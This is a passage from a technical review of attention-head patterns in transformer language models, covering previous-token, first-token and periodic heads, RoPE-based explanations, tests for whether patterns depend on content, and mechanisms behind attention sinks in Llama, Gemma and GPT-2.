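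Choosing the largest column has a similar flaw. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and similar models. If "most" means the total over all rows, a perfectly uniform head would also qualify, because only the first token is included in every row.

Comparing the largest diagonal with the second largest is more informative. By that measure, the layer 4 head that Vig and Belinkov singled out ranks far above GPT-2 small's other previous-token heads. Requiring a minimum score as well would exclude heads with little attention on any diagonal.

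### Mixed and periodic patterns

Súkeník and colleagues have a separate label for heads that combine the first token with a diagonal. The first token and the diagonal must together hold at least 60% of the weight, and the diagonal must hold at least 10% of that combined weight. A head with 35% on the first token and 30% on the previous one falls short of the 40% required for either pattern alone but qualifies as mixed. A head with 62% and 5% is an ordinary first-token head, since the diagonal holds only 7% of the combined weight. A head with 38% and 15% gets no label, although those two positions hold more than half of its weight.

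An average can't show how a mixed head divides its attention. One head might give half its weight to the first token and half to the previous token in every row. Another might attend entirely to the previous token in half the rows and entirely to the first token in the rest. Both score 0.5 on each line, but the entropy of a row is 0.69 nats for the first head and zero for the second. A stored pattern could replace the first head, but not the second if the words determine when it switches, as they do for the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B.

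Other heads have several parallel diagonals at regular intervals. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, trace these to the rotations in RoPE. If one rotating pair of numbers dominates the keys, a head's scores rise and fall with distance like a cosine wave, and a new diagonal appears after each full turn. For pair *m*, a RoPE base of *c* and a head dimension of *d*, the spacing in tokens is

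$$T = 2\pi\, c^{2m/d}$$

Qwen2.5-7B has a base of one million and a head dimension of 128, so the formula gives a spacing of 9.7 tokens for pair 2 and 18.5 for pair 5. For the slowest pairs, the spacing is millions of tokens, so only one diagonal fits in a prompt.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a head with a single diagonal, whose keys had their dominant component in a very slow pair. They moved that component to pairs 2 and 5 and recomputed the attention. Parallel diagonals appeared in both cases, closer together for pair 2. Lowering the base to 100,000 also brought the diagonals for pair 5 closer together, as the formula predicts. The experiment shows that one dominant pair is enough to produce periodic diagonals, but it doesn't measure how many trained heads have them.

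A search over a few short distances can easily miss such heads. Cheng and colleagues skipped distances from 5 to 499 because related words tend to occur near each other, which makes the effects of position and meaning hard to separate. Their lists would therefore leave out a head with diagonals at distances 18, 37 and 55. Plotting the slash score at every distance would show these diagonals as a row of evenly spaced peaks.

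### Searching without a list of patterns

The scores described so far detect only patterns that a researcher has thought to look for. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) treats attention patterns as images and uses a vision model to group them. The study covers three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code models, on Java files cut to 256 tokens. A masked autoencoder divides each pattern into squares of 32 by 32 weights, hides half of the squares and learns to reconstruct them. This teaches it to summarise a whole pattern in 512 numbers.

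They trained it on 72 million patterns, after taking the logarithm of the weights so that a few very large ones wouldn't dominate. They then compressed each summary to eight numbers and clustered the patterns of each head separately, about 110,000 per head. The clusters included diagonals, vertical lines, combinations of the two, and square structures that Katzy and colleagues had not seen described before. No slash score or first-token score would pick out the square structures.

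A head that always falls into one cluster has a stable kind of pattern, but it isn't necessarily locked to a fixed distance. Katzy and colleagues found that a single cluster could contain patterns with diagonals in different places. They count this as a strength because it makes the method robust to changes in token order, but it means a cluster can't replace the slash score. Conversely, similar square patterns at different scales ended up in separate clusters. The logarithm also makes faint lines easier to see, so a visible diagonal may hold very little weight. Because every input had 256 tokens, the clusters don't show what happens to a pattern on longer prompts.

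Yang and colleagues look at the queries instead of the finished attention pattern. They measure how similar each query is to the previous one in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using maths problems and other prompts. When queries change little, a head tends either to return to the same tokens, which gives vertical lines, or to move along a diagonal if the keys also change little. When queries change a lot, attention tends to jump around the text. Query similarity is therefore a convenient way to shortlist heads for closer inspection, but it doesn't identify which position a head attends to. A head that keeps returning to one important word can have very similar queries, yet it would attend to a different position in another text.

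Low similarity isn't conclusive either. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough change in the query must change the scores before the softmax, but the attention weights need not change much. If the first token's score is far above the others, it can change a lot while the token still receives nearly all the weight. They also describe "seasonal" patterns, which repeat at regular intervals in structured text such as code or data records. These patterns are predictable even though neighbouring queries differ, and the interval comes mainly from the text.

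*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) classifies heads without a threshold. For each row, the method multiplies every weight by the length of the corresponding value vector and finds the token with the largest product. A head is called a Retriever if this is most often the current token, a Mixer if it is most often the first token, and a Reset head otherwise. The name "Retriever" is confusing because other researchers use "retrieval head" for heads that search the whole text for relevant information.

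In the five models they measured, current-token heads made up 6% to 17% of all heads. First-token heads were the largest group in Gemma-7B, at about 51%, and in LLaMA-3.2-1B, at about 60%. In LLaMA-2-7B, the "other" group was the largest, at 69% to 74%, so first-token and current-token heads together made up less than a third. But Kiya and colleagues counted 93% of that model's heads as first-token heads.

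Prompt length may explain part of the gap, since Kiya and colleagues used 64 tokens and Mudarisov and colleagues used up to 1,024. But the methods also differ in what they measure, because one multiplies each token's attention weight by the length of its value vector. The first token's value vector is typically between a third and a twentieth of the usual length. If a head gives 60% of its weight to a first token whose value vector is a tenth of the usual length, the product is 0.06 times the usual length. Another token with 8% of the weight and a value vector of the usual length has a larger product, 0.08, so the head no longer counts as a first-token head.

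The classification therefore describes which token contributes most to a head's output, and it can't be used to count fixed patterns. Previous-token heads and uniform heads both fall under "other", along with heads that attend to whatever is relevant. Adding a fourth outcome for the token one place back would separate the previous-token heads. Each head also gets the label that fits the most rows, which may be fewer than half of them.

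## Checking that a pattern does not depend on the words

A high slash score doesn't prove that a head's pattern is independent of the words, since a head that matches words by meaning can also put much of its weight on recent tokens. To test for independence, a researcher has to change the words and see whether the weights stay on the same positions. The easiest way is to compare the patterns already recorded on different prompts. Testing on random text requires a new set of prompts, and shuffling requires many altered copies of each prompt. Examining the queries and keys that produce the pattern takes the most work.

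### Comparing prompts

Li and colleagues use two scores for how much a head's pattern varies between prompts. Both start from the mean pattern, the average of the head's patterns on *N* prompts of the same length *T*. The variance score adds up the squared differences from that mean:

$$s^{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(A^{(n)}_{i,j}-\bar A_{i,j}\right)^2$$

A score of zero means that the head produced the same pattern every time. Each row adds at most 1 to the sum after division by *N* − 1, so the score can't exceed 1/*T*, which is 0.00024 on 4,096 tokens. Even the head whose pattern varies most therefore gets a low score, and scores from prompts of different lengths aren't comparable.

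The forward-KL score measures the divergence of each row from the mean row:

$$s^{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(A^{(n)}_i \,\|\, \bar A_i\right)$$

For a single row, write *a*⁽ⁿ⁾ for the weights on prompt *n* and *ā* for their mean. The logarithm of *ā* is the same for every prompt, so averaging over prompts turns the weights that multiply it into *ā* as well:

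$$\frac1N\sum_n\sum_j a^{(n)}_j\ln\frac{a^{(n)}_j}{\bar a_j} \;=\; \frac1N\sum_n\sum_j a^{(n)}_j\ln a^{(n)}_j-\sum_j \bar a_j\ln\bar a_j \;=\; H(\bar a)-\frac1N\sum_n H\!\left(a^{(n)}\right)$$

The score is the entropy of the mean row minus the mean of the row entropies. A program can compute it in a single pass by keeping running totals of the rows and their entropies.

Suppose a row has two visible tokens, and the head puts all its weight on the first token in one prompt and on the second in another. The rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their mean, (0.5, 0.5), looks uniform. The mean row has an entropy of 0.69 nats and each separate row has an entropy of zero, so the forward-KL score is 0.69 nats. This is the highest possible score for two prompts. The maximum for *N* prompts is ln *N*, so a head that put all its weight on a different token in each prompt would score 3.47 with 32 prompts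 and 6.21 with 500. Researchers therefore need to report how many prompts they used.

Li and colleagues also show that no fixed pattern comes closer to the recorded patterns than their mean, by either squared error or forward KL. Each score therefore measures the error left by the best fixed pattern, which is why Li and colleagues rank heads by variance when choosing which to freeze.

The two scores can rank heads very differently. Suppose a head divides its weight evenly over 500 of 1,000 visible tokens on one prompt and over the other 500 on the next. Its pattern has changed completely, and the forward-KL score is again 0.69 nats. But that row adds only 0.002 to the variance sum, compared with 1 for the head that moved all its weight from one token to another. Diffuse heads therefore tend to get low variance scores. Among 118 heads in Li and colleagues' model, variance had a rank correlation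 of −0.80 with normalised entropy. Forward KL is thus safer for checking uniform heads, although variance worked better for freezing heads.

How variable a head is seems to be settled fairly early in training. A quarter of the way through, the ranking of heads by variance already correlated with the final ranking at 0.87 to 0.90, and by the midpoint the correlation was 0.95 to 0.97.

Neither score means much if the prompts share the same words. If every prompt opens with the same instructions, a head that attends to one word in those instructions will appear perfectly stable. The prompts should differ at every position except BOS, though they will still share the regularities of normal writing.

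### Random tokens

Cheng and colleagues removed those regularities by building 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each, with every token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Such text has no grammar or topic that could make a head attend more strongly at a particular distance. They ran the prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B and recomputed the slash score of every head whose score on real documents had reached 0.1 at a distance of zero to four.

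Most of these heads kept more than half their score, and scores on random tokens were generally similar to or higher than those on documents. A head whose score fell from 0.1 to 0.05 would still score about 35 times as high as a uniform head on prompts of this length. The preference for a particular distance clearly doesn't depend on meaningful text.

Training built the slash pattern into particular heads, since other heads in the same models share the architecture but don't have the pattern. This is a more accurate description than Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is intrinsic to the model architecture. The attention weights also depend somewhat on the words. If they didn't, a head would score the same on random tokens as on documents. A higher score on random tokens suggests that some words in real text draw weight away from the diagonal.

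The test gave similar results at distances of 500 to 5,000, but it is much easier to pass at those distances because the original scores were already close to the uniform level. For example, at a distance of 1,000, a head with an original score of 0.001 would keep more than a third of that score even if it became completely uniform on random tokens.

### Shuffling the earlier tokens

Random tokens change everything at once, and the result is unlike anything the model saw in training. Shuffling keeps the same tokens and changes only their order. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define two ways in which a head can respond. Write *x_j* for the token at an earlier position *j*, and *g*(*x*, *j*) for the score, before the softmax, that the current token would give to a token *x* in that position. Let π be any reordering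 of the earlier positions. For every such reordering and every earlier position *j*, the conditions are

$$\text{positional:}\quad g(x_{\pi(j)},\,j)=g(x_j,\,j)$$

$$\text{symbolic:}\quad g(x_j,\,\pi(j))=g(x_j,\,j)$$

If the attending token stays the same, a positional head gives a position the same score whichever token is there, while a symbolic head gives a token the same score wherever it appears. Suppose the words "red", "green" and "blue", in that order, have scores of 5, 1 and 2, and "red" and "blue" change places. A positional head still gives the three positions 5, 1 and 2, while a symbolic head gives them 2, 1 and 5.

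Both definitions apply to a head on a particular input, so the same head can be positional on one text and symbolic on another. A head without position encoding is symbolic on every input, because its scores don't involve *j*. If all the earlier tokens have the same key, a head with RoPE is positional, because its scores can differ only through position.

A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version of this that also covers heads that come close to both. Let *D*_pos be the average squared change in a position's score when a randomly chosen earlier token takes that position, and let *D*_sym be the average squared change in a token's score when it moves to a random earlier position. Then the variance of the scores λ that the head actually gives to the earlier tokens satisfies

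$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)\;\le\; D_{\text{pos}}+D_{\text{sym}}$$

The proof compares the scores of any two earlier tokens, *j* and *k*, in two steps. The first step replaces token *j* with token *k* in *j*'s position, which leaves the score unchanged if the head is positional. The second step moves token *k* back to its own position, which leaves the score unchanged if the head is symbolic. A head that is both therefore gives the two tokens equal scores, and the softmax turns equal scores into equal weights.

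The theorem leaves out the current token's attention score for itself. So a diagonal head that puts 99% of its weight on the current token and spreads the rest evenly would count as both positional and symbolic, although its full attention row is far from uniform.

To apply these ideas to trained models, Urrutia and colleagues divide a prompt into blocks and swap two blocks at a time. They record the average weight per token in each block before the swap, *d_i* and *d_j*, and in the same places afterwards, *d′_i* and *d′_j*. The scores use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

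$$s_{\text{pos}}=\sum_{\text{swaps}}\alpha\,\cos\big((d'_i,d'_j),(d_i,d_j)\big),\qquad s_{\text{sym}}=\sum_{\text{swaps}}\alpha\,\cos\big((d'_i,d'_j),(d_j,d_i)\big)$$

The factors α add up to one and give more influence to swaps between blocks with very different weights.

High values on both scores are weaker evidence of uniform attention than the theorem might suggest. A purely positional head that gives a weight of 0.08 to the block in one position and 0.02 to the block in the other, both before and after the swap, has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.47. If the weights are 0.08 and 0.04, the symbolic score rises to 0.8, even though one block still gets twice as much weight as the other.

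Urrutia and colleagues ran this test on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads. Each prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, then asked about one of them. Heads in early layers had high positional scores, and heads in late layers tended to be more symbolic. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, which they take as support for the theorem. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself, because when the two blocks differ a lot, the weights after a swap can't closely match both the original pair and its mirror image.

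The results also depended on which person the question was about. Symbolic behaviour was most common for questions about the first person on the list, and positional behaviour gradually became more common as the answer moved towards the end. A head classified using one kind of prompt may therefore behave differently on another.

This set-up would need changing to test heads locked to a short distance. It measures attention only from the last token of the prompt, and the swapped blocks are sentences in the list. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the last one, which the swaps never move, so its score depends on the remaining weight. The same is true of a first-token head, because the prompt opens with instructions before the list begins. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, so the score is the same whether the remaining weight is 1% of the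 row or all of it. Measuring from many positions and swapping nearby tokens would fix this for previous-token heads.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tracked the two scores while training small 12-layer models, with one head per layer, on 17-token puzzles. In the number puzzle, the last token gives the number of places to go back. The token there is either the answer or another number to go back by, and a puzzle can take up to four jumps. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of characters, and the second character of one pair matches the first of the next pair to visit.

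Both scores started high in every layer because the untrained heads spread their attention almost evenly. Accuracy reached its maximum once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads, while the number puzzle needed positional heads to make the jumps and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. The model learned one-jump number puzzles first and longer ones later, as more positional heads formed, but it learned letter puzzles of all lengths at nearly the same time. This timing fits the idea that the model needs specialised heads, but the experiment didn't test whether accuracy suffers when heads are prevented from specialising.

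### Inside the head

A pattern that survives changes of wording could still depend on words that nobody tried. Examining the queries and keys can show why a head's pattern stays fixed. With RoPE, the score is a sum of contributions from the rotating pairs of numbers. If every token has the same query and every token has the same key before rotation, the score that position *i* gives to position *j* is

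$$\text{score}(i,j)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{d/2}A_\ell\cos\big(\theta_\ell\,(i-j)+\varphi_\ell\big)$$

Here θ_ℓ is the speed at which pair ℓ rotates, in radians per token. The amplitude *A_ℓ* depends on the size of the query and key in that pair, and φ_ℓ is the angle between them. The formula no longer depends on the words, only on the distance *i* − *j*.

Cheng and colleagues tested how nearly this holds. They stacked a prompt's queries into one matrix and its keys into another, with one row per token. Such a matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single vector. They measured how close each matrix came to rank one by the share of its total squared length that lies along one direction. For heads that favour a distance of zero to four, the average share was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both in each of the three models, while the average over all heads was lower. The lengths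 of the vectors also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean.

These results don't fully justify the formula, because it requires both the queries and the keys to be nearly constant. The current word can still change which distance gets the most weight if only the keys are constant, and a word with an unusual key can attract extra weight if only the queries are. Even with a share of 0.9, the words can matter, since the remaining tenth of the squared length corresponds to a component a third as long as the main one.

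Cheng and colleagues traced the near-constant vectors to their source in the first layer. In Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, the token embeddings have a large component in common, so they lie roughly on a cone around one direction. The matrices that produce these heads' queries and keys preserve that shared component and mostly remove the differences between words. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they attribute the effect to large bias vectors, which the model adds to every query and key whatever the word, although one sentence in the paper compares the sizes the other way round. Neither the token embeddings nor the query and key matrices have low rank.

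#### How the rotations produce a peak

A head favours a distance Δ if the angles φ_ℓ make every cosine reach its maximum when *i* − *j* = Δ. One rotating pair isn't enough to do this well. The fastest pair turns one radian per token, so it has almost completed a turn after 6 tokens and is within 0.02 radians of seven full turns after 44. A head that relied on this pair alone to attend to the previous token would give almost the same score to the token 45 places back.

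Other speeds remove these false peaks. The table shows three pairs with equal amplitudes, all aligned to peak at a distance of one.

| Distance | 1 radian per token | 0.3 radians | 0.03 radians | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.23 | 0.98 | 1.72 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 2.05 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 1.67 |

The fastest pair separates the previous token from its neighbours. The middle pair lowers the score at distance 7, and the slowest lowers it at distances 45 and 64. With amplitudes of 10 instead of 1, the previous token's score is about 5 above those of its neighbours, so the softmax gives it roughly 150 times as much weight as either of them.

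Cheng and colleagues checked which rotation speeds matter in the trained models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they divided the 64 pairs into a fast group, which completes a turn in 6 to about 470 tokens, a medium group, which takes about 580 to 44,000, and a slow group, which takes longer. They switched off the rotation for six pairs in one group at a time and recomputed the slash scores. In all three models, switching off fast rotations lowered the scores most, switching off medium ones lowered them mildly, and switching off slow ones changed them least. The formula predicts this, since the slowest pairs barely rotate over 6,000 tokens and so add nearly the same amount at every distance.

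They also prove that a small two-layer transformer learns a previous-token head when its embeddings share a common component and its cosines add up to a sharp peak. The proof assumes that all the cosines have equal amplitudes, which may not be true after real training. But when they added up the cosines for the most active pairs in the three language models, they found a similar peak.

Urrutia and colleagues found a slightly different division in Gemma-2-2B when they treated each rotating pair as a small head of its own. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. In some heads, the fastest pairs scored high on both measures and had nearly uniform attention. Barbero and colleagues had found that the positional heads in Gemma 7B relied on the fastest pairs. Averaging over blocks may explain some of the difference. A sentence such as "Alice likes the color Red" has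 about six tokens with its line break, and the fastest pair completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so the pair's highs and lows largely cancel when averaged over a block. These pairs may also have been too weak in most heads to favour any position.

Barbero and colleagues could reliably identify positional heads by their heavy use of the fastest rotations. This distinguished the two positional heads in Gemma 7B's first layer from the other 14 before anyone looked at their attention patterns. They also proved that RoPE can place the highest score at any chosen distance, though the proof doesn't establish how much higher that score will be than the scores at other distances.

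Without position encoding, a head can form neither a diagonal nor a previous-token pattern, as Barbero and colleagues show using a text that repeats a single token. Later layers don't help on such a text, because averaging identical values gives the same result at every position. A different first token would make the positions distinguishable, because its share of an even average shrinks as the text gets longer. Earlier work showed that a transformer can in principle recover positions from the causal mask, but Barbero and colleagues doubt that this is practical.

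The cosine formula applies only to RoPE. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fixed-distance heads may depend more on context in models that add position information only at the input, as GPT-2 does, but they didn't test any such models.

#### Longer prompts

A head that passes these tests on short prompts may not pass on long ones. In the 2026 study, Urrutia and colleagues calculate that when a head uses a single rotation speed and vectors of length one, the best position's score on a prompt of *n* tokens can exceed the next best by at most 2π²/*n*², or about 0.002 at 100 tokens. The gap is this small because, among that many positions, at least one other must bring the pair almost back to its starting angle. Their model for the number puzzle failed almost as soon as prompts became longer than in training, but their model for the letter puzzle stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens.

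They saw a similar difference when they gave one-jump versions of the puzzles to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning turned off. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on numbers and above 65% on letters. These scores don't show what the heads were doing, since a model might also fail because it miscounts. The limit for a single rotation speed doesn't apply directly to trained heads, which can combine many speeds, but it is a good reason to repeat any test at the longest prompt length that matters.

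### Where the tests disagree

Comparing prompts measures content-independence directly, so it should usually settle a disagreement between tests if the prompts are varied enough. The other tests help explain the result or find words that the prompts left out.

Comparing prompts and shuffling tokens give the most sharply conflicting results. Urrutia and colleagues (2025) construct a head that attends to a position determined by the number at the end of the prompt, such as 3 or 7. All the keys are the same, and the number sets the angle of the query. Shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the attention pattern, so the head is purely positional. But replacing the 3 with a 7 moves the attention weight to another position. If the head puts nearly all its weight on one position at a time and 16 positions come up equally often, its mean attention row is uniform and the forward-KL score is close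 to ln 16, or 2.77 nats. A stored pattern would be useless for this head. The 2026 number-puzzle model learned a similar mechanism, with keys that pointed in one direction and queries whose direction varied with the number.

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B could wrongly pass several tests for fixed attention. Suppose an apostrophe draws the head's attention away from BOS at a given position in one prompt out of 50. The attention row for that position then has a forward-KL score of about 0.10 nats and a variance of 0.04 out of a possible 1, so the head looks almost fixed. It would look even more fixed on random tokens, which would rarely include an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues also show that the head uses the fastest rotations to detect an apostrophe one place back, so a search for heads that use those rotations would classify it as positional. The largest change in any single row would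 reveal such exceptions, which the average scores hide.

Heads that follow the BOS token cause a different kind of disagreement. If every prompt begins with BOS, such a head has the same pattern on ordinary text and on random tokens. Moving BOS shows that the head tracks the token rather than its position, as Kiya and colleagues found for most of the apparent first-token heads in Mistral-7B. Such a head is symbolic under the definitions of Urrutia and colleagues, but its pattern can still be stored as long as every prompt starts with BOS.

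## Why so many heads fix on the first token

In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 90% of heads put at least 40% of their weight on the first token. That token is usually BOS, which is the same in every text, so it seems strange that it gets so much attention. The most common explanation is that attending to the first token lets a head add almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add.

### How a head can do nothing

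Softmax makes the weights in each row sum to one, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero. It can still keep its output small by giving nearly all its weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.95 and its value vector has a length (norm) of 0.05. The other tokens share the remaining 0.05, and their value vectors each have a length of 1. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The others together contribute at most 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, when their value vectors all point the same way. The head's output is therefore at most 0.0975 long, less than a tenth of the length of the other tokens' value vectors.

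"Value" here means the vector after the output projection, since the projection can change its length. The high weight and the short value both matter, as the table shows for other tokens with values of length 1.

| Weight on first token | Length of its value | Longest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.098 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.364 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

In trained models, the first token's value vector is typically between a third and a twentieth of the usual length, so a head with 95% of its attention there could add almost nothing or still add a sizeable vector. Some tests for removable heads therefore measure the head's output instead of its attention weights. If the first token is BOS, the vector the head adds from it acts like a constant bias.

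*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually short keys and values. Its keys get high scores despite their length because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries. For a query of length 1, a key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8, while a key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 scores 1.0.

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B uses this arrangement. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the head's value vectors on a sample text and found that the shortest was at BOS and the longest at the apostrophe. The head therefore changes the residual stream very little by default and a lot just after an apostrophe.

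### Heads that are idle only on some texts

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) argue that many heads switch in this way between an active and a dormant state. They first trained a one-layer model with a single head on an artificial task. Every sequence began with BOS, and most characters were drawn at random according to how often they follow the previous character in Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeated the one two places earlier, so "at" was followed by "a".

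The feedforward network learned to predict the ordinary characters, while the attention head learned to copy. At a "t", "e" or space, the head attended to the character before it. Everywhere else it attended to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which had the shortest value vector. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the model did worse than random guessing at copying, but its other predictions were unaffected.

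Guo and colleagues found similar behaviour in layer 16, head 25 of Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia articles, this head attended mainly to BOS, and setting its output to zero hardly changed the model's loss (its prediction error). On code from GitHub, it attended to other tokens, and the same intervention made predictions much worse. They say many heads depend on context like this, but they picked this one because its condition was easy to describe, so this example doesn't show how common such heads are.

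On code, this head's attention pattern varies, and removing the head hurts the model's performance. A researcher who tested only Wikipedia text would probably conclude that the pattern is fixed and that the head can be removed.

Guo and colleagues also explain how training could produce such heads. If the model can already predict the next token without a certain head, and adding the values of ordinary tokens would only make the prediction worse, training moves the head's weight towards the token whose value does the least harm. Once most of the weight is on BOS, its value is added at nearly every position, so training shrinks that value too, which makes BOS an even better place for unneeded weight.

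In a simplified version of the model where the BOS value is already small and constant, the BOS score provably grows like half the natural logarithm of training time. The softmax raises *e* to that score, so the weight on BOS relative to another token grows with the square root of training time. Training ten times as long multiplies that ratio by about 3.2. In OLMo 7B, a language model with public training checkpoints, the first token's score advantage in layer 24 also grew roughly logarithmically between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, while the token's value shrank.

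The proof doesn't show that such heads have to form, because the simplified model can settle into a state where BOS has a low score. But the softmax seems to matter, because when Guo and colleagues replaced it with a function that doesn't force weights to sum to one, the model learned both parts of the artificial task without concentrating its attention on BOS. Some newer models add gates or learned sink parameters that serve the same purpose.

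### How the first position stands out

Hundreds of heads can find the first token only if something in its residual stream marks it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced this mark to the first two layers of Llama models. Their explanation starts from the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a single value vector, while every later token gets a mixture of several.

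Mixing tends to make the output shorter, because values that point in different directions partly cancel. If all values have length 1 and the average cosine between two different values is *a*, the expected squared length of the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \text{output}\rVert^2 = a + (1-a)\sum_j p_j^2$$

where *p_j* is the weight on token *j*. For the first token, the sum is 1 and so is the expected squared length. For a token that spreads its weight evenly over ten values with *a* = 0.25, the result is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, which corresponds to a length of about 0.57. Peng and colleagues saw the same trend in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, where the output length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the 65th.

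The feedforward networks then amplify this difference. After two layers, the first token has a very long vector that points in almost the same direction whatever the token is. Later layers rescale each vector before using it, so their heads can identify the first token by its direction.

This explains why removing BOS matters so little in Llama models. Peng and colleagues found that removing it from Llama 3.2 1B lowered the share of first-token heads from 90% to 79% across all layers, but only from 91.5% to 90.9% excluding the first two. In Mistral 7B, the share fell from 87% to 2%. They suggest that Mistral never learned to mark the first position because its attention window kept tokens far into a text from attending to the first one, but they didn't test this.

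#### Testing RoPE and the causal mask

RoPE gives these models information about position, but it seems to explain little of the attention to the first token. Kiya and colleagues tested this on texts without BOS by rotating the first token's key as if the token stood at a randomly chosen later position. The share of first-token heads barely changed in Llama-2-7B (93.1% to 92.7%) and fell slightly in Qwen2-7B (81.7% to 79.3%). None of the five models showed a large drop.

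The first token always attends only to itself. Forcing the token at position 16 to do the same raised the share of heads that gave it more than 0.3 of their weight from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Attending only to itself is therefore enough for a token to attract many heads in most of these models.

The RoPE test changed only the first token's key and left all the queries alone. It therefore rules out the first token's own rotation as the main cause, but RoPE may still contribute. The result also applies only to first-token heads. Fixed-distance heads in the same models do depend on the rotations.

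#### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 marks the first token in another way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies the 124-million-parameter version. Besides its learned position vectors, GPT-2 has a learned bias that it adds equally to every query, so the bias raises or lowers a given key's score by the same amount whichever token is attending.

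The first layer's feedforward network turns the position vector of the first token into a signal with a few extremely large coordinates. The key matrices in later layers are especially sensitive to those coordinates, and the resulting key lines up with the query bias. This gives the first token a high attention score almost regardless of the text.

Ran-Milo and colleagues checked each part by changing it and measuring the average attention weight on the first token. They used layers 4 to 11 of the 12 and counted only attention from the second half of each 40-token text.

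| Change | Weight on first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feedforward networks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, the position vector matters far more than the word. When the first token was given the second position's vector, it still attended only to itself, but later tokens put almost no weight on it. A token that attends only to itself therefore doesn't necessarily draw attention in GPT-2, although this was enough in most of the RoPE models. The two results are compatible because training can build different circuits for the same pattern. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models lack one part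 or another of the GPT-2 circuit and still have first-token heads.

A very long vector may also not always be necessary. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the first layer in which at least half the heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention weight. In Qwen3, this happened at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for forty, but the sudden jump to extreme values came at layer 6 in both groups. For the ten early prompts, at least half the heads therefore passed the 0.3 threshold before the jump.

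Yang and Song found an earlier sign in how the differences between token vectors were spread across directions, usually two to three layers before the attention changed. This spread can influence whether heads attend to the first token, but its effect varies by model. Altering only the spread weakened later first-token attention in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened it in GPT-OSS.

### Limiting how much tokens mix

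The explanation so far is that idle heads avoid adding something harmful to a particular prediction. Barbero and colleagues propose that heads attending to BOS benefit the model as a whole because they mix very little information between tokens. Too much mixing over many attention layers makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart.

They show this with an upper limit on how strongly a small change in one token can affect another. The limit is the sum, over every route through the layers, of the product of the attention weights along that route. The residual stream adds 1 to the weight each token gives itself. Suppose a two-layer model with one uniform head per layer reads BOS and then tokens *a* and *b*, so *b* gives weight 1/3 to *a*. A change in *a* can reach *b* in the second layer, which contributes (1 + 1/2) × 1/3, or in the first, which contributes 1/3 × (1 + 1/3). The total is about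 0.94, leaving aside a constant for how much each layer can amplify a change.

If both tokens instead give BOS a weight of 0.9, *a* has 0.1 left for itself. If *b* splits its remaining 0.1 evenly between *a* and itself, the total falls to 1.1 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.05, or about 0.11, roughly a ninth of the uniform figure. The total is only a limit, and it ignores that changing a token can also change the attention weights.

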